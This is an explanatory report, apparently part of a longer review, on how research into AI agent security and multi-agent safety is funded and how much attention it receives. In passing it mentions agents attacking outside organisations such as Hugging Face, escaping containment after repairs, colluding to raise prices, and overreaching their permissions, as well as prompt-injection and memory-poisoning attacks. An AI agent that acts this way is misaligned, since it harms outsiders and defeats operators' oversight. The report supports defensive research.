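The call has four research areas. Applicants can build realistic test environments, study how groups of agents behave, strengthen the systems that agents use to identify and trust one another, or develop ways to monitor and control many agents at once. The funders put particular weight on test environments because without them researchers can't easily compare results from the other three areas, according to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a copy of the full call on the grant-search site Granted AI. They want simulations that use leading models and run for extended periods, and they want applicants to explain when the results would hold outside the simulation. Such an explanation would address one of the main weaknesses of the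 experiments by Vaid, Srinivasan and Paliskara, which don't show how often the situations they study occur in practice.

The funders exclude work on the safety of a single agent, including defences against prompt injection, jailbreaks and malicious web content. The Cooperative AI Foundation also excludes non-technical work, "toy systems" and solutions in which one party controls all the agents. That last exclusion would probably rule out appointing a safety lead, which helped the teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, because it depends on a single employer. Research on ten offices whose agents compete for one engineer would fit well.

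Companies can't lead a project, but they can join one led by a university or non-profit. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences usually pays for long projects in yearly instalments that depend on progress. It also limits overheads to 10%, so more of the money goes to research, but a university with higher overheads has to cover the rest from other sources.

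ARIA's own programme, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million to help agents coordinate securely on people's behalf, both online and in the physical world. Applications for its first grants closed in March 2026. *UK's ARIA Opens £50M Fund for Trustworthy AI Agent Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that applicants could request £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months. ARIA now accepts proposals continuously and reviews them every quarter. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*, gave a cut-off of 31 October 2026.

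Grants go to open-source tools and fundamental theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tool projects. In one, a Cambridge team and the SINE Foundation are setting up a centre for cryptographic trust infrastructure. In another, a researcher at Edinburgh is developing an agent that reasons about the security of protocols used by several agents. A third, also at Cambridge, would embed watermarks in robots' movements. Two theory teams are applying cryptography and complexity theory to AI. Their questions include whether confidentiality can be built into an AI system's design, and whether a model can learn to support each answer with a proof that others can check.

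The programme also includes a competition, the Arena, which ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes as a physical space in the UK where agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. The strongest teams will share a prize pool of several million pounds. An economy with real transactions could expose failures that a simulation would miss. Because of the Arena, the £50 million has to cover prizes and robotics as well as software, so considerably less than the full amount is available for office assistants and payment agents.

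Some of the tools ARIA is paying for under the programme could also help a firm that uses only one agent, if the projects succeed. They include sandboxes (isolated environments) that rely on protected areas of a processor, and software that captures what a user requires and produces verifiable reports of what an agent did.

Among the smaller grants, the Cooperative AI Foundation offers doctoral students $7,000 a year for conferences and computing. According to its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, this round will not cover tuition or living costs. Recipients therefore need another source of funding for their positions, as do those who receive credits from Thinking Machines.

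### Product spending and open research

Businesses also buy protection for their agents, and investors back the companies that sell it. This spending pays for a lot of engineering that grants wouldn't cover, such as connecting a monitor to a particular mail system and responding to its alerts at night. Without that work, most research results would never protect anybody. But a large market for security products wouldn't necessarily produce the research those products need.

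Customers pay for products that work on their own systems. The seller has reason to keep its methods private and little reason to publish the attacks that got through, so other people can't check whether the protection works or use it to solve related problems. An open study might protect no one in its first year, yet give every seller a better method or keep them all from pursuing one that fails. Negative results are especially unlikely to come from product spending, because a company can't sell the finding that its approach fails.

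Some companies pay for research outside the company. Mace AI (2026) is funding a doctoral student at the University of Virginia for the 2026–27 academic year, in a laboratory that develops ways to evaluate advanced agents. Greg Frank, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, values university research partly because it produces methods that others can inspect and verify independently.

Private firms can also do open research. Gray Swan sells security testing, but its public competition produced a paper on 13 models that anyone can read. It is therefore more useful to classify research by whether its results are public than by who paid for it. A university project that ends in a confidential report for its sponsor would do little for the field.

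### Why buyers may pay too little

The funders of the $10 million call expect market forces to solve some, but not all, problems with groups of agents. They ask whether each proposal addresses a "clear market, coordination, or incentive failure". Economists would expect such failures wherever whoever pays for safety gets only part of the benefit.

Suppose a safeguard costs c. It saves the buyer b in expected losses and saves other people e. A buyer who considers only the firm's own interests pays if b > c, but the safeguard is worth having overall if b + e > c. The market therefore fails to provide it when

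b < c < b + e.

For example, the office manager could spend $5,000 a year to make the assistant less likely to leak suppliers' bank details. If this saves the firm $3,000 and the suppliers $4,000 (all invented figures), the total benefit is $7,000, but the firm would lose $2,000. The suppliers might offer to contribute, but they would first have to know about the risk and agree on how to split the cost.

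AI agents have already harmed outsiders. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's tests and had no say in how OpenAI isolated them. Two of the organisations that Claude attacked hadn't noticed, and victims can't ask for compensation for an attack they don't know about. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Under the October practices, operators should take reports from affected outsiders and coordinate with them, but because the practices are voluntary, victims have little they can enforce.

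Shared tests are hard to fund for a different reason, which is that firms can benefit from them without paying. Suppose a test environment costs $2 million to build and is worth $20,000 to each of 500 firms. Its total value is $10 million, five times its cost, but no firm would spend $2 million to gain $20,000, and each would prefer to wait for the others to build it. Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary of comments to NIST includes requests for several goods of this kind, such as common benchmarks, a vulnerability database, agreed definitions of incidents and ways to share information.

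Data about incidents also benefits organisations that did not pay for the investigation. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to find its own incidents, and this benefited both Anthropic and the organisations it warned. A company that considers only its own reputation would disclose less than other companies need to know.

According to the full text of the $10 million call, new protocols for communication between agents tend to be designed for usefulness ahead of security. They become harder to correct once many firms have adopted them, because each firm has a reason to stay with the protocol everyone else uses, even if a safer one exists. Early developers mostly compete for users, while the losses from a weak design may fall on people who join years later. This is a reason to fund security work before a protocol becomes widespread. The call's funders chose to strengthen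 existing systems partly because replacing them is already difficult.

### The reasons deployers already have to pay

One argument is that companies lose business when their agents aren't safe, so they have a commercial reason to work on problems such as prompt injection without a charity's encouragement. Riggs and colleagues found wide agreement among respondents that security concerns are keeping organisations from adopting agents. A developer that could remove those concerns would win customers. NIST makes a similar argument for its initiative, warning that without confidence in agents, their adoption could be stunted.

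Deployers also suffer many of the losses themselves. If an AI office assistant pays the wrong supplier, the money comes out of the firm's account, and if it deletes invoices, a manager has to ask for them again. Fines and lawsuits can make a company pay for some of the harm it does to others. The European Commission has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their tests. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that a large developer can have strong reasons to act even when someone else is the direct victim.

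Companies also help pay for open research by contributing to these grant programmes. A big company that builds models, runs agents and operates the services those agents use benefits more from a shared test than a small office does, so it may be willing to pay for the whole test. But it may also prefer questions that are convenient for its own products, which is a reason to want some funders that have no products to sell.

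This reply is persuasive where buyers lose money from unsafe agents and can tell which products would protect them, but often they can't tell. An office manager who saw only the models' results against Reflection's fixed attack could have chosen a model that adaptive attackers almost always beat, and its seller would have had little reason to improve it. Competition over safety therefore depends on trustworthy common tests, which are among the things buyers are least likely to fund.

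Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a submission to NIST from the think tank CNAS, warn that without security frameworks adoption could stall or proceed unchecked. Only a stall would put much pressure on sellers to improve security. If customers adopt agents despite the risks, because rivals are doing so or the dangers are hard to see, sellers can do well without making agents secure. The Computing Community Consortium, a body of computing researchers, asked NIST to create incentives for industry to build security in from the start, which implies that existing incentives are too weak.

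The reply is weakest for agents that work for different principals. The firm can fix its own assistant, but it can't make every competitor's assistant reserve one slot at a time. A seller of assistants also gains little from a product that leaves appointments for other sellers' customers. Companies whose agents collude may even have an incentive to allow it, because they benefit from higher prices.

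### Problems with and without a clear funder

Comparing the programmes' stated aims with the research problems shows roughly which problems could receive funding. A broad grant might also fund work on a problem that its funder never mentions, and eligible work may not receive a grant.

| Research problem | Funding that could reach it | What has no clear funder among these programmes |
|---|---|---|
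| Separating instructions from data | Grants for research on models | A programme aimed at a provable separation |
| Turning a user's wishes into a checkable policy | ARIA's tools for capturing requirements | A known limit on translation errors |
| Changing permissions during a task | General safety grants | Telling a legitimate change from a manipulated one |
| Tracking information through a model | ARIA's theory grants on confidentiality | Finding which inputs influenced an output |
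| Identity and records | NIST, ARIA and the $10 million call | Reliable summaries of long activity logs |
| Recovery after a compromise | NIST's incident guidance, which isn't a grant | Showing that a repaired agent is trustworthy |
| Teaching agents to stop or ask | Alignment grants, Thinking Machines' credits, developers' own training | Common tests with a simulated user |
| Teams of agents within one firm | Developers' own research | Independent work on responsibility within a team |
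| Agents with different principals | The $10 million call and ARIA | Legal research, which the call excludes |
| Incident data | NIST's voluntary reporting practices | Running a shared database |

Of the topics listed, identity is the best covered, which makes sense for a shared system because every seller has to recognise the same credentials. But an agent with valid credentials can still misread a request or follow a planted instruction, so work on identity shouldn't replace work on the other topics.

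By contrast, none of these programmes makes it a stated priority to study how to tell whether an agent is fit to resume work after an incident. Under NIST's practices, operators verify containment before they restart an agent, but this only checks the restrictions around the agent. Whether the agent itself is fit is a separate scientific question. Businesses would presumably pay for a reliable answer. Until there is one, they can buy a fresh copy of the agent more easily than proof that the old one is safe, so sellers have less reason to work on the harder problem.

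Neither of two kinds of funder fully covers research on teams of agents within one firm. The $10 million call excludes solutions that need a single party in charge, on the reasonable assumption that no such party will exist when agents belong to different firms. Companies that sell teams of agents have their own reasons to study them, but customers could miss a failure like the one in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task for a long time because the finished program still runs. A fairly small grant could pay an independent group to repeat that experiment with other developers' models.

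Several funders support shared test environments, but mostly for groups of agents. The Arena will test coordination, and the call's simulations must involve agents with different principals. A researcher who wants to test a single assistant in a realistic office, with a mailbox, a payment service and an attacker who learns from failure, would have to seek a general safety grant or build the office within a larger project about many agents. A simulated economy needs working offices anyway, so its designers could let other researchers run a single assistant in one at little extra cost.

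## How much attention the work receives

Grants fund only part of the research on agents, so they are an incomplete measure of how much attention it gets. Other measures include the number of papers, the number of researchers, and the amount of safety information that developers disclose. These counts are rough and often disagree, mostly because the people compiling them define "safety" differently.

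Paper counts alone can't show that a topic is neglected. A topic with few researchers is neglected only if it needs more, and deciding that requires judging how much harm the problem could do, how hard it is, and whether more research would help. Engineers already know how to cap an office assistant's payments, so that topic could do without papers. But nobody knows how to show that a hijacked assistant is fit to use again, and 50 papers on that might still be too few.

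### Safety papers at the large conferences

A July 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), except NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as mainly about AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with the sharpest increase between 2023 and 2024.

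Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a similar rise in a study of how safety research treats racial harm. That study covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the same three. Safety papers went from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. The two counts sort safety papers into similar subjects:

| Subject | July 2026 count | Silva's count |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
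| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 (1.9%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| All safety papers, including other subjects | 2,328 | 2,182 |

In both counts, interpretability and alignment training make up about half of the safety papers. Multi-agent safety makes up 1.9% (45 of 2,328) in the July count and less than 1% in Silva's. Timing may explain part of that difference, since 999 of the papers in the July count are from 2026 and none of Silva's are. Classification also matters a good deal with numbers this small. If Silva's classifier had assigned 20 more papers to multi-agent safety, the topic's share would have doubled.

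### What the conference counts miss

Neither count has a category for agent security. A paper on prompt injection would probably go under red-teaming, adversarial robustness or safeguards. In the July count, these three categories contain 783 papers, a third of the total, but the published figures don't show how many of them concern agents. The total number of safety papers on agents could therefore be several times the 45 listed as multi-agent.

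Classifying papers from their abstracts adds some error. Silva had a second language model repeat part of the work, and the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics. They agreed 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper, which is only moderately better than chance because most papers passed that test. One of the study's authors checked the disagreements in two samples and agreed with the original label in 96 of 131 cases. Errors of this size hardly affect a thirteenfold rise, but they could easily distort a category with 19 papers. Both counts also used models from the same developer, DeepSeek, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated classifiers.

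The choice of venues probably matters more. Neither count includes the main security conferences, where much work on attacks and access control appears. Both also leave out preprints and company reports, so neither would include METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident or OpenAI's own account of it.

Silva also recorded the evidence each paper used. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system. These figures are a more direct sign of thin coverage than the subject labels, because an agent's behaviour can change so much with its setup. But they come from abstracts, and some papers may describe a real deployment only in the body.

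### Reviews of agent security

Security researchers usually count relevant work by searching databases for research on attacks and defences, discarding what doesn't fit their criteria, and reading the rest. Of five such reviews from 2026, *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) has the smallest collection and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues) has the largest. The other three are *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues), *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues), and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu).

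| Review | Period searched | Works kept | A rule that affects the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | January 2023 to March 2026 | 50 | Includes five papers on older security engineering |
| Baek and colleagues | 2022 to 2026 | 66 | Leaves out attacks that involve only a standalone model |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Up to July 2026 | 98 | Accepts security advisories and incident reports |
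| Chu | January 2021 to April 2026 | 116 | Most preprints from before 2025 needed 20 citations |
| Kim and colleagues | 2023 to October 2025 | 128 | Gives priority to leading conferences and high-impact preprints |

These totals depend mostly on what the reviewers were willing to include. They don't measure how the field's size changed over time, since the largest collection has the earliest cut-off date. Chu started with 1,634 records, had 1,121 after removing duplicates, and kept about one in ten of those. Mostafavi (2026) reports 206 works in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, but these include regulatory standards and general papers on how agents reason. The five totals in the table add up to 458, but that sum counts many papers several times.

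The reviews show that the subject is young and growing. Of the 50 papers Chen and colleagues collected, 31 date from 2025. Chu counts 31 papers from 2025 and 22 from the first four months of 2026, a total of 53, although another passage in the review gives 44 for the same sixteen months. Chu also dropped the citation requirement for preprints from January 2025 onwards, which would have raised the count somewhat even if researchers had written no more papers.

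Interest in agents generally has also grown fast. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than twice as many papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. Research on agent security could therefore be growing quickly and still be falling behind the agents it is meant to secure. None of the five reviews measures whether it is falling behind.

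### Crowded and nearly empty areas

Prompt injection is the most widely studied kind of attack. It appears in 38 of the 98 sources that Truong-Le and colleagues kept. Attacks through tools and attacks on memory and retrieved documents appear in 21 each. Attacks among several agents appear in 12, and manipulation of an agent's goals or plans in 4. A source can count under more than one kind of attack.

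The coverage of safeguards is more uneven. Truong-Le and colleagues extracted 452 safeguards from their sources and sorted them by the stage of an attack at which they help. The examples here use the office assistant:

| Type of safeguard | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Allow the assistant to use only approved tools | 247 (54.6%) |
| Detection | Flag a suspicious request to send the payment list | 141 (31.2%) |
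| Containment | Run the assistant in an isolated environment | 48 (10.6%) |
| Correction | Remove a planted note from its memory | 14 (3.1%) |
| Recovery | Warn suppliers who received false messages | 2 (0.4%) |

The boundaries between these types are debatable. For example, permission design counts as prevention while least privilege counts as containment, so the 10.6% figure understates the amount of work on limits outside the model. Before resolving their differences, the two coders had found 412 and 218 safeguards, and they agreed on the type for only 69% of the safeguards they both found. Still, no plausible recoding would make recovery nearly as common as prevention.

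Proposing a safeguard also takes less work than testing it. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases where a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. In 382 of them, nobody had tested the safeguard against that attack. Among the other 278, the reviewers rated the protection as strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Some of the attention that prevention and detection receive might therefore do more good if it went into evaluating existing safeguards, since a shortage of proposals is not the main problem in those areas.

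Chen and colleagues found a similar imbalance by type of paper. Their collection has 11 papers on attacks, 12 on defences and 10 benchmarks, but only 3 audits and 2 papers on running agents in practice. Attention is also uneven in research on robots and other physical agents. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), the interfaces through which an agent acts appear in 29 attack records and 46 defence records. Communication among agents appears in 4 attack and 4 defence records, and networks and external services appear in 6 attack and 2 defence records.

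Chu makes the strongest claim about gaps. The review divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model up to governance, and attacks into four classes by how long they take to have an effect, which gives a grid of 28 cells. Six of these cells cover slow or hidden attacks in the top three layers: coordination among agents, the wider ecosystem of tools and suppliers, and governance. One example is a false instruction that spreads from one agent's memory to another's over several weeks. Chu argues that these six cells contain the most severe threats, but they received 9 of 144 assignments (6.3%) while making up 21% of the grid.

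That is useful evidence of where papers are scarce, but an even spread is not a guide to what the field needs, because some cells may describe attacks that are rare or easy to stop. One person also did all the coding. Chu also found that seven of the 28 cells have no published defence, but this is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems because the review contains only 18 papers mainly about defences. The papers in the review cover an average of 1.24 cells each, so 18 papers would fill about 22 cells even if no two overlapped, leaving about six empty whatever the researchers had chosen to study. Kim and colleagues found 60 defence methods in a shorter period, so some of the seven cells may be empty only in Chu's collection. Three of the seven are a better reason for concern because they contain documented attacks.

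The reviews seem to disagree about memory. Baek and colleagues list it among the areas where evidence is concentrated, but Chen and colleagues consider the protection of an agent's long-term memory a weak point. Both could be right, since researchers may have shown many ways to plant false memories without finding good ways to prevent or remove them. The subject is also changing quickly. Between Chu's two rounds of searching, the number of papers on memory attacks that persist across sessions rose from 3 to 6.

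Heavy coverage of one attack can also hide a gap within the same subject. Some agents search the web and write research reports. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker can mislead such an agent with false data that contains no instructions, so work on prompt injection covers only part of the danger. A supplier's false price list could mislead an office assistant in the same way.

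Baek and colleagues are the most cautious about interpreting gaps in the research. They examined the evidence in detail for only 22 studies, all of which had released code, data or other materials, and most of which tested single agents. They warn that the gaps they found describe the studies they selected, and that the missing work may exist elsewhere.

### What developers disclose

Developers may test their agents extensively without publishing a paper, so their own documents are another place to look. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They recorded 45 pieces of information about each as of the end of 2025, using public sources and correspondence with the companies, but did not test the agents.

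Only four of the 30 agents had a system card (a developer's report on safety and testing) about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Nine developers published capability scores for their agents.

Eight of the 45 items for each agent concerned safety. Across all 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety entries were blank. The share of blank entries was highest for products that businesses use to build their own agents (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%). Browser agents were also among those that acted with the least human involvement.

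A blank means the researchers found nothing public, though the company may have run tests without publishing the results. HubSpot, for instance, reports that an outside firm tried to break into its agent product, but gives neither the method nor the results. The Index also does not count tests of the underlying model, such as OpenAI's tests of the models behind HubSpot's agents. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes Leon Staufer, the lead author, complaining that many developers focus on the model and disclose little about the agent built on it.

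The companies had four weeks to correct the entries. Fewer than a quarter replied, and four gave substantive comments. Since the first release in February 2026, the number of blank items has risen from 198 to 227 of the 1,350 total, and the number of agents with known incidents or security concerns has risen from five to eight.

The 2025 edition was still the latest on the project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), in June 2026. Its figures therefore predate most of what companies have published about their agents this year, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures of attacks on outside systems. Those two companies were already among the ones that published the most, so their disclosures probably added little about the agents with the least public information.

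### What company laboratories publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five large companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The companies' work increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with what the researchers considered high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and coding errors.

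Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives. Another obstacle is that outside researchers mostly lack access to the company logs that show how these systems behave with real customers. This would affect research on agents more than research on chatbots, because an outsider can at least question a chatbot but can't see what an AI office assistant did in somebody else's mailbox.

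An older review covered 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found few or none on multi-agent safety and predicted that the companies would have little incentive to research the topic more. By the end of 2026, that forecast looked too pessimistic because Anthropic had published experiments on groups of agents and Google DeepMind was helping to fund outside research on them.

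Attempts to measure the share of a company's research that goes to safety have not worked well. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post, classified the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, and reported a clear decline in Anthropic's safety share. A reader then noticed that the analysis had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another objected that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so nobody can calculate safety's true share from published work. That objection seems decisive, though the number of safety papers a company publishes may still be informative.

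### How many people do the work

Estimates of the number of researchers are older and cruder. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, published that September, estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in other work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Nobody appears to have published a comparable total for 2026, but the analysis found that technical staff had been growing by 21% a year. Extrapolating at that rate from the roughly 620 technical staff counted in 2025 gives about 750 a year later.

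The analysis assigns each organisation to one category. Of the 645 staff it counts, 21 work at five organisations categorised as AI security and 11 at two categorised as multi-agent alignment. The interpretability organisations have 122. These figures are particularly unreliable for agent research. All 40 Anthropic staff in the count are listed under interpretability, although Anthropic also works on prompt injection and multi-agent systems. The analysis lists three staff for the security company Gray Swan, lists one organisation twice, and omits security engineers at banks, software firms and cloud providers.

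Readers of the analysis objected that it counts people at organisations known for AI safety, while many academics do the same work under another name. The July 2026 paper count supports this objection. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked (16%) had one. Even allowing for some missed links, people outside the known safety organisations now write most of the safety papers at these conferences, and a staff list drawn from those organisations will miss them.

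Safety's share of conference papers has risen steeply, even though a commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that work on making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year, faster than the safety organisations' 21%. Ordinary machine learning researchers taking up safety topics may explain the difference. The supply of new specialists may be rising too, since one forecast put the number of people completing AI safety fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. However, fellowships are temporary, and the forecast doesn't estimate how many fellows would study agents or stay in the field.

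### Neglected, or counted elsewhere

The conference counts include hundreds of safety papers on the inside of models but only a few dozen on groups of agents or monitoring. These counts may understate the attention agents receive, because much of the work could be appearing elsewhere. Of the 50 works that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 37 were preprints and only 10 had appeared in peer-reviewed venues, so a conference count would have missed at least four-fifths of them.

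Prompt injection is still unsolved, but difficulty is clearly a better explanation for this than neglect. It is the most widely covered attack in the security literature, large companies test for it, and hundreds of people took part in Gray Swan's competition.

Recovery, by contrast, can justifiably be called neglected, because it receives little attention and there is evidence that the work is needed. Security engineers have long been concerned with recovery, so any research on it outside the safety field should appear in the security reviews. Those reviews contain almost nothing on it, and no major grant programme makes it a stated priority. OpenAI's agents got out again soon after the July repairs, which is good reason to think the work is needed. A better test of whether the agents were safe to restart might have prevented the breach of Hugging Face.

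Research on groups of agents is a small part of every count, but its current share is harder to judge because the counts are out of date. The three experimental studies of cheating, responsibility and shared resources all date from autumn 2026, after both the July count and the last search by Truong-Le and colleagues. If they are typical of what is coming, research on multi-agent safety will look much less sparse in 2027. The subject was probably neglected in 2024 and may now be catching up.

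Some work falls between alignment and security. Truong-Le and colleagues covered only malicious attacks, not ordinary model errors, and the other security reviews draw similar lines. That scope is reasonable for a security review, but it leaves out the kind of overreach that ToolPrivBench and FORTIS measured, as well as teams of agents in which none checks the overall result. The conference counts might include papers on these problems but do not list them separately. The amount of research on ordinary overreach is therefore unknown, even though most of the events that Google DeepMind's monitoring flagged did not come from attacks.

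A better count would cover both literatures and record whether each study tested a whole agent or only a model, whether it included an attacker, and whether the system was in real use. The July 2026 data are public, so one could start by checking in how many of those 783 papers on red-teaming, robustness and safeguards the model had any tools.
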